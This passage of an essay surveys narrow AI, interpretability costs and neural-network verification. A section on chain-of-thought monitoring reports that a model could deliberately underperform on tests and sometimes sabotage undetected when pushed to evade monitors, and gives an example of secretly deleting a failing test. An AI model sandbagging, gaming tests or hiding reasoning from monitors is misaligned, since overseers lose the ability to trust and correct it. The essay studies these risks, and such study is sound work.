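*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) comes closer to that. It describes a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In most such models the experts specialise in features such as prepositions and punctuation, so a text on any subject needs nearly all of them. In EMO, all the tokens in a document had to draw on the same limited pool of experts. Because a document usually sticks to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as mathematics or code, without anyone labelling the data.

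The researchers then deleted all but the experts most relevant to one subject. EMO's scores on that subject fell by about one percentage point with a quarter of the experts left, and by about three with an eighth left. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. With all its experts, EMO was roughly as good as the ordinary model.

This suggests a possible explanation for the Llama result. Skills can be spread across a network because its training did nothing to keep them together, and developers can change the training. But Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to save memory, and a high score on the chosen subject doesn't show that the other subjects are gone. Testing for leftover skills is harder than testing for wanted ones. Every reduced version of EMO also keeps the parts that all subjects share.

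### Whether specialists come to resemble one another

A system trained on only one subject from the start could still develop mechanisms that would work in others. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read chemical formulas as text, and others use the positions of atoms in space. Each model turns a molecule or material into a list of numbers, called a representation, and similar things usually get similar numbers. The researchers found that different models' representations were significantly aligned, and that the representations became more alike as the models' performance improved. They suggest that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

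If they are right, specialist models in neighbouring sciences develop general-purpose machinery, one of the marks of generality, without anyone intending it. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that the similarity scores aren't compared with chance. Suppose the score is 0.30 for two weak models and 0.35 for two strong ones. If matching the items at random still gives 0.10 for the weak pair and 0.20 for the strong pair, then agreement beyond chance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15.

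Different measures of alignment also disagree. The 2025 study found strong alignment between two families of models of atoms, Orb-v3 and MACE. In 2026, Li and Walsh compared which items the Orb-v3 models and a group that included MACE place close together, and found almost no overlap. A model of protein sequences and a model of protein shapes could also group the same proteins together just by recognising families, because proteins that share an ancestor tend to have similar sequences and shapes.

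The idea that specialist models converge is therefore still unproven. Even if they do, a shared representation of matter would make them general only within the physical sciences. It might help an engineer adapt a model of molecules to study battery materials, but it would not give the model any knowledge of people or politics.

### What a capable agent must know

There is a mathematical argument that some general machinery is unavoidable. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

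- It has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other. A single game of chess doesn't qualify, because captured pieces never return.
- The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent can see the complete state.

The agent itself must not choose at random, and it must be competent. For every goal made up of at most *n* steps, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ measures how often it fails when an ideal agent would have succeeded. Someone who can ask the agent what it would do can then estimate *P*, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

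√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method relies on forced choices. For example, a warehouse robot might face a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. The questioner offers the robot a choice between two goals: the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot chooses "more than 20" when *k* is 20 and "at most 90" when *k* is 90. It switches when *k* is around 70, so the questioner can estimate how reliable the door is before the robot has touched it. If the robot can handle goals of 101 steps with a δ of 0.1, the formula puts the error at no more than about 7 percentage points. With goals of 10,001 steps, that limit falls to about 0.7 points.

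The formula gives no useful limit when *n* is 1. This is expected because Richens and his co-authors prove separately that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be perfect without containing any such model. They also tested a version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

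In this theorem, a "general" agent is one that can reach many goals in *one* environment, not one that is competent in many domains. A robot that is competent only in a warehouse must contain a model of that warehouse, but the theorem doesn't imply that it knows anything about chemistry or people. Its world model is useful for many jobs inside the warehouse and perhaps for none outside, so it would not make the robot general in the sense that matters here. The theorem doesn't apply to a system with one fixed goal, such as Stockfish, which only tries to win. Richens and his co-authors add that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one, because the agent also has to know what causes what.

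The theorem is more worrying for agents whose environment is large. An agent that could take on any long project at a drug company would work among scientists, suppliers and regulators, so its model would have to include how they behave. A real company doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because it keeps changing and nobody can see all of it, so the theorem is only a rough guide here. It still supports MIRI's view that a system which completes varied projects in the open world can't know only about medicine. It gives no reason to doubt that a tool that scores molecules can stay narrow, because such a tool doesn't pursue long goals.

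### Many skills or one algorithm

Michaud and his co-authors end by asking what makes general models general. A model may contain a huge number of separate skills, each with its own circuit. In that case, engineers should in principle be able to transfer the circuits for one subject into a small network and get a specialist as good as the original. Alternatively, a single unified algorithm may produce most of the model's ability in every subject. Then a narrow system as strong as a general one might be very hard to build, because the algorithm that made it strong would also make it general.

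The experiments with removable modules suggest that both are partly true. Roland and colleagues also tried an older design, DEMix, that gives each subject its own module but has no shared core. It did badly on subjects with little data because every module had to learn the basics of language for itself. Adding a shared core solved that problem, and specialised knowledge still stayed in the modules. Roland and colleagues speculate that as models grow, more of their improvement in a subject comes from knowledge specific to that subject, which would explain why removing modules works better in larger models.

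That is encouraging for narrow AI as far as knowledge is concerned, but it is less clear where a model's abilities to plan and to reason about unfamiliar problems are located. If they are in the core, engineers could delete every module except the one for virology, and the system could still learn almost any other subject.

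## What transparency costs in capability

Engineers who delete a model's virology module know roughly what the model has lost, but they still can't understand how the rest of it works. If people could only understand weak systems, anyone who insisted on transparency would have to give up capability. The tradeoff depends heavily on the task. A transparent model can predict loan defaults from a spreadsheet about as well as an opaque one, while a language model built for readability can need hundreds of times more computation than an ordinary one.

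### Short rules for tables of data

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a complete rival model:

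1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two models were about equally accurate on that county's data. CORELS keeps its lists short by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Short lists are also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake.

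COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks, because it is secret rather than complicated. Rudin says people could probably read it if its makers published it. Her other evidence is better. A 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on the same data. Her team gained much more from being able to read the results, which exposed errors in the data.

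Rudin suspects this happens often, because finite data usually allow many different models that predict about equally well. If that set of models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one. Whether a young man is arrested again depends on many things that court records don't contain, so even a very complicated model can find only a limited number of patterns in them.

Language and images differ from court records in two ways. First, nobody has prepared the data. "Number of prior offences" means something before any learning starts, but a single pixel doesn't, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. A network has to construct its own features, and this causes most of the opacity. Second, text and images contain far more for a model to learn. A reader who knows more chemistry can better predict the next line of a chemistry paper, so making the model more complex keeps improving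 the results long after it would have stopped helping with court records.

Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data, but she is hopeful about images too. She describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, because the head and throat match. Networks like this have been about as accurate as the black-box networks they are based on. A user can see which comparisons determined the identification, but not why two heads count as alike, because an ordinary deep network still calculates their similarity.

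### Forcing most connections to zero

In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train language models whose neurons have fewer connections and more distinct functions. The researchers trained small models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept nearly all the weights at first, then gradually kept fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

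They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and connections) that could do the task when they froze everything else at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One of them closes quotation marks. Python programmers can put text in single or double quotes, but they have to end with the kind they began with. The circuit works as follows:

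1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

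The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It does the task almost perfectly by itself, and the model fails if the researchers delete it.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and compares the result with a threshold. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two brackets average 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the circuit would treat a long nested list as flat. They tried some, and the model closed them wrongly. Dense models of similar ability, whose mechanisms they couldn't read, made the same mistake.

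OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand, taking about a day on each. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the explanation covers 9 of them. The corresponding parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. These models could only predict Python, so making a system narrow isn't enough to make it readable.

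A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But one weight can take part in many circuits, so explaining individual weights does not yet explain the whole model.

### The price and how it moves with scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. At that rate, a company that could train a dense model for $1 million would have to spend $100 million to $1 billion to train an equally capable sparse one.

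Gao and colleagues found that in a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. But when they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the network larger, the circuits got smaller and the predictions got better. In a larger network, the same number of connections can go in more places, and each neuron has fewer of them. So a developer with more computation can have a model that is both more capable and easier to understand.

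This improvement has been limited so far. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to train a readable model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, but say it is infeasible to train one at the frontier this way.

They also tried to make an existing dense model easier to interpret by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translated between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the wrong mark. This method doesn't reduce the dense model's capability. But the results are preliminary, and the sparse model is an adequate guide to the dense one only to the extent that the two work in the same way.

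### A readable layer in a larger model

Other developers have accepted less complete transparency in larger models. Guide Labs announced a language model with 8 billion parameters in *Steerling-8B* (2026). The company claims that users can trace any token the model generates to the relevant parts of the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to the training data. It says users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

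*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times more computation. Part of that gap may come from its smaller amount of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much capability is lost by making the model readable. Still, that loss appears to be far smaller than for sparse models.

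It also seems to provide less transparency. A forum post, likewise titled *Steerling-8B*, points out that the concepts come at the very end of the network, just before it chooses a token. According to the post, training rewards the model for matching concepts to labels as well. The writer worries that a model trained to score well under the tool that inspects it could look interpretable even if the named concepts had no real effect on its decisions. Showing that suppressing a concept changes the output would answer part of this objection. But even if the concepts control the output, most of the computation goes into deciding which concepts should be active, and the layers that do this remain hard to interpret.

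### Turning a network into a program

Instead of building a readable network, people can train an opaque one and then replace it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS that turns small networks into ordinary Python code without human help. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory. The method has four steps:

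1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights without changing what it does.
3. Look for patterns in the hidden states. For a network that adds binary numbers, the states fell into four tight clusters, which two bits can represent. One bit turned out to be the digit to write down and the other the digit to carry.
4. Find the shortest formulas that connect these bits to the input, and write them out as a program.

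With clearer variable names, the program for addition looks like this:

```
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    digits = []
    for c, d in zip(s, t):
        digits.append(carry ^ c ^ d)
        carry = carry + c + d > 1
    return digits
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), the program starts from the right, where 1 and 1 give 0 and carry 1. The next column gives 0 and carries 1 again, and the last gives 1, which makes 100, or 4. Children learn this method at school, and the network learned it without being given the rules. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers, including pairs they had not tested.

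When MIPS works, it sacrifices no accuracy, since the program it produces has to get everything right. But it solved only 32 of the 62 tasks it was tested on. The test included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 cases, or 48%, a network had mastered the task but MIPS couldn't extract a program from it. The tasks were simple. MIPS could add numbers in base 2 but not in base 3, and could find the sum of the last seven numbers in a list but not the largest number so far. Some failures occurred because the hidden states were too noisy, and others because the network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of in separate steps. Many of the failures were narrow, so a better version might solve more tasks.

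GPT-4 Turbo, a general model of the time, also attempted the 62 tasks by writing code from examples. It solved 30, including 11 that MIPS had missed. Its programs are as easy to read as those from MIPS, although nobody can read GPT-4 Turbo itself. An opaque general system can therefore produce a transparent narrow one if the task has a program short enough for people to follow.

### Teaching people what a network knows

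Nobody has found a short program that evaluates chess positions perfectly, and there may not be one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, had the more modest aim of extracting new concepts from AlphaZero. It learned only from its own games, so its network might contain concepts that people don't know. They searched the network for such concepts and picked positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters then got better at solving such positions.

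This method doesn't reduce AlphaZero's capability, because it leaves the network unchanged. It fits Aguirre's hope that tools will make human experts more capable. But four players are a small sample, they were among the people best able to learn, and solving selected positions is easier than winning games. Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn some of AlphaZero's apparent knowledge, but not how much of it they can't learn. A grandmaster who has learned a few of its concepts still couldn't reliably predict its next move, so an overseer would gain less from this method than a student would.

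### Reading the written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is an easier source of information. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 article that models' chains of thought seemed informative about behaviour such as deception, but called relying on them entirely "brittle". Several OpenAI researchers had also signed a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

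A model's written reasoning gives only a partial view of how it reaches an answer, because the model can do short pieces of reasoning inside the network, between one word and the next. The text is also an output like any other, so a model can learn to leave things out of it. An overseer therefore learns much more from finding a plan to cheat in the reasoning than from finding none.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). OpenAI defines monitorability as how far a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour (quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*). For example, if a model secretly deletes a test that its code keeps failing, its reasoning is easy to monitor if it mentions the deletion. OpenAI called the change a "substantial decrease",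 as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of this, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

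These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but if those flags depend partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that had become harder to detect.

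For a model's reasoning to stay useful, somebody has to read it, and OpenAI says monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company takes significant computation. Developers also have to be careful about punishing a model for what it writes, because it may learn to write something more acceptable and still behave the same way.

Transparency may limit capability most by ruling out more efficient designs. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, a network that runs its input through the same layers several times. A network that uses its 50 layers four times for each word does 200 layers' worth of work between one written word and the next, but stores the weights of only 50. It can therefore do more reasoning that nobody can read, for less money.

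Nobody has established that this design caused the decline in monitorability. A more capable model might leave out more steps whatever its design. Several of the experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning.

### Methods, rivals and long explanations

Transparency reduces capability for at least three reasons, one of which is that current methods are inefficient. Sparse models run inefficiently partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and only about 60 trillion on everything else, so a sparse model starts with a disadvantage of roughly 16 to 1. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for better software and training, but argue that even a purpose-built chip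 would need extra wiring to handle each weight separately. Better methods should reduce the extra computation that their kind of transparency requires, but are unlikely to eliminate it.

Competition can lead companies to choose opacity even when a transparent model would perform almost as well. A company can sell a secret score based on 130 factors, but it can't charge much for three rules about age and prior offences. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative is to make sellers report how accurate an interpretable model would be, so that buyers can see how much accuracy they gain from the secrecy. With language models, the pressure towards opacity comes from efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI's effects, told OpenAI's chief scientist that other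 developers might sacrifice more readability even if OpenAI didn't. He urged the chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. If every developer followed such a standard, readable models would still be less efficient, but no developer would lose customers to a less readable rival.

The third cause is that some tasks may have no short explanation, which would remain a problem even with perfect methods and no rivals. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". This possibility deserves to be taken seriously because Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself.

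A long explanation can still be useful. Suppose a bank uses 10,000 simple rules to detect fraud. Nobody could keep them all in mind, but if only three apply to a particular payment, a customer can find out exactly why the bank refused it. Rudin makes the same point about logical models, which can be large even when the explanation for each decision is small. In Deep Blue, by contrast, even a single move depended on millions of positions.

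People who want a capable system they can understand should therefore look for tasks in which each decision depends on only a few things. Narrowing the task helps if it removes enough of what each decision depends on. Confining Deep Blue to chess didn't remove enough, and confining OpenAI's sparse models to Python made only a small part of their computation readable.

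## What can be proved about a capable system

People don't have to understand a network to prove something about it. A computer can do the reasoning, as long as people understand the property they want and trust the program that checks the proof. If this approach worked on every network, it would matter much less that nobody can understand large ones. So far, it works well on small networks, and on large ones only for very limited properties.

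### Bounding a tiny network

Most of these proofs concern networks made of ReLUs. A ReLU is a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*). Consider a network with one input, *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. The input feeds two ReLUs, and the output is the difference between them:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*).

A person can see that *y* is always 0. Suppose a program has to prove the weaker claim that *y* never exceeds 0.1.

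The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, records only the lowest and highest values each unit can have. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts *y* between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. Those bounds are correct but useless here. They allow one ReLU to be 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen because both have the same input.

A better method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, so that its bounds depend on *x*. On this range, ReLU(*x*) is at least *x*/2 and at most (*x* + 1)/2. Therefore *y* is at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 1/2 and, by the same reasoning, at least −1/2. These bounds are twice as tight, but still too loose to prove the claim.

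An exact method splits the problem into cases. If *x* is negative, both ReLUs are off and *y* = 0 − 0. If *x* is positive or zero, both are on and *y* = *x* − *x*. Either way *y* is 0, which proves the claim. Once a case fixes which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value standard software can find quickly.

The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns to check, which can double with each added unit. Two units have up to four patterns, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as the main thing that kept exact methods from working on larger networks.

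### From aircraft warnings to image classifiers

Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to avoid most of the splitting in *Reluplex* (2017). Their program looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property:

1. It writes the network's weighted sums as linear equations, adds the condition that the property fails, and ignores the ReLUs for the moment. If the equations have no solution even then, no counterexample exists and the property holds.
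2. If they have a solution, some ReLU may have an output that doesn't match its input. The program corrects that unit and solves the equations again.
3. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated corrections don't settle the matter.

*DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex can often disregard many of the ReLUs, which cause most of the difficulty in verifying a network. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

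Katz and his colleagues tested their method for proving properties of neural networks on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for possible advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property they tried to prove was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 a single proof could take from seconds to days, and some never finished.

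ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem. The property held in 139 cases and the programs found a counterexample in the other 47, so even a network built for aircraft safety can violate properties that its designers would want it to satisfy.

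The competition's networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those above with splitting into cases. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | the drone stays stable | 80 of 80 |
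| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice is acceptable across a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Power flow predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | predictions stay close to the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | tiny changes to an image don't change its label | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but it consists of simple operations. Transformers multiply varying quantities together, and the results are harder to bound. The proofs also differ greatly in scope. Those about the drone and the aircraft cover whole regions of possible situations, while a proof about VGGNet16 covers only one photograph and its near-copies.

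Developers train some networks to be easier to verify, but this training reduces accuracy. One set of problems in the competition uses networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. Two networks were trained to resist changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The one with the higher provable accuracy classified 57.2% of photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove for 35.5% that no such change would alter the correct answer. With a tolerance of only 2 steps, the same design classified 83.5% correctly, with proofs for 66.0%. Good ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these photographs correctly. This loss of accuracy is much larger than the few percentage points that separate many transparent models from opaque ones.

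A single fast method that works on every network is also unlikely. Another set of problems encodes logic puzzles as ReLU networks, so that each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. The puzzles are instances of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that any program can solve every instance of such a problem quickly.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. It is hard to tell whether these proofs were correct, because the problem setters had removed the images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main competition, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check. That would matter even more if AI writes the verifiers.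 Two people had Anthropic's Claude write the second-place program, Vibecheck, in about two months.

### What it costs to verify ordinary software

Programmers have a reason for each part of an ordinary program, and a proof can follow those reasons. Software is therefore easier to verify than a neural network of similar size, but verifying it still takes a lot of work. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) puts the main proofs at around 165,000 lines and the whole development at about 200,000, which is about 23 lines for each line of C.

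Verifying the kernel originally took about 20 person-years according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), and about 22 according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). The survey notes that the proofs don't cover complicated jobs such as memory management, because these lie outside the kernel. When the developers added one feature, verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

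Verifying a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, involves a smaller version of the same burden. The verified compiler CompCert has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have cut this cost substantially. GPT-4 proved about 27% of a selection of theorems from the seL4 project. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with only 7 billion parameters that proved 51.67% of a different set of 660 seL4 theorems. General models could still fail at the project's unusual style of proof. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two of them identified what an example theorem was about but didn't find a valid proof. The paper's own system, which combines a trained model with conventional proof tools, proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark.

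In those tests, people had already divided the work into theorems, which is a large part of the job. Coding agents have since taken on whole projects. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of a tutorial on F*, a language for verified programs, dates the change to late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 appeared. Agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs.

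The most impressive case is probably xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, down to the individual bytes that the processor runs. The project took 102 days, including developing a new proof framework. The proofs are about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, which is ten times seL4's ratio. Their length hardly matters to the researchers, who use a proof checker instead of reading them. The two projects proved different things about different kernels, and calendar days can't be compared directly with person-years, but the reduction in effort looks very large.

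Making proofs easier to produce doesn't guarantee good software. A blog post, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), summarises an experiment by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software and a verification tool confirmed 49,280 separate claims about it. Supervising the agent took roughly 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the software by hand. At that rate, the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4 would fall to between six months and a year. But the proofs missed several critical defects.

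A proof covers only the properties that somebody specified. An agent could prove that a program never crashes while reading the certificates that websites use to identify themselves, but the program might still accept an expired one. As agents take over writing proofs, people need to spend more of their time deciding what to prove.

Proof can also make a program less efficient. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent wrote two versions of several compiler optimisations, steps that make compiled programs run faster. The agent proved one version correct for every program it might receive. The other version justifies its result each time it runs, and a checker confirms the justification. The versions proved correct in advance were slower, apparently because the agent had chosen data structures and algorithms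 that made the proofs easier. More work could probably narrow the gap, but for now checking each result allows a faster compiler than verifying the whole system.

General models do much of the work of producing verified narrow programs. This fits ARIA's decision to stop training specialised AI for its mathematical tools. General models help far less with neural networks, because a table of weights contains no reasoning for them to follow.

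### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Researchers who study the insides of networks can supply some of those reasons. Jason Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then proved lower limits on how often the models were right.

Without any understanding of the model, the only complete proof is to try every list. If each list contains four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, lists. But suppose researchers find that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Simplifying a little, they can then check these two steps separately, using thousands of calculations instead of millions. They compare every pair of numbers to check that the larger one gets more attention, which takes 64² = 4,096 comparisons,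 and they check that the model copies each number correctly.

Gross and his colleagues wrote proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding of the model, and found that more understanding made the proofs more efficient. A proof also tests the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model and an explanation and returns the worst performance consistent with both. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the guaranteed accuracy falls well below the real accuracy.

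The main obstacle is what Gross and his colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never matches a trained network exactly, and the remaining differences have no pattern that a proof could use. Suppose there are 100 such differences, each of which can shift the score of an answer by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total shift is typically no more than about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score in the same direction, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost always choose it, but the proof fails.

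One remedy is to accept an argument about typical errors instead of the worst case. This might work for larger models but would give up the certainty that makes a proof valuable against rare failures or a deliberate attack. The experiments also used single-layer models on a toy task. They support the idea that transparency and proof help each other, but don't show that either is feasible for a leading language model.

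### Why a general predictor has to be complex

Better tools can't remove every limit. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Shane Legg, 2006) proves two theorems about programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An endless string of 0s has very low complexity because a few lines of code can print it.

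According to the theorem about size, if a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less, then

*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. In other words, the predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it is sure to learn.

The proof relies on a sequence that always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last bit will repeat. Every guess is wrong on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … For any predictor *p*, a program can generate such a sequence by running *p* and outputting the opposite of each prediction. That program is only slightly longer than *p*, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*. If *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, because *p* never learns it.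 So *p* can't be much simpler than *n*.

A predictor that can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity can't be simple, but a narrow one can handle complicated data with a short program. For example, one such program can learn any sequence that repeats the same block forever, even if the block is a billion random bits long. These sequences can be far more complex than the program because they all have the same kind of pattern.

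Legg also proved that, for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to express claims about predictors, there is a number *m* such that for any *n* above *m*, nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity *n*. Suppose such proofs existed for very large *n*. A short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one for a given *n*, and print the predictor. The program would contain little more than the axioms and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. It would then be a short description of a predictor that must have a complexity of about *n*, which is a contradiction.

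Legg estimates that *m* is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. A thousand bits is 125 characters of ordinary text, so the limit applies even to quite small programs. Predictors that powerful exist, but nobody can prove that any particular predictor is one of them.

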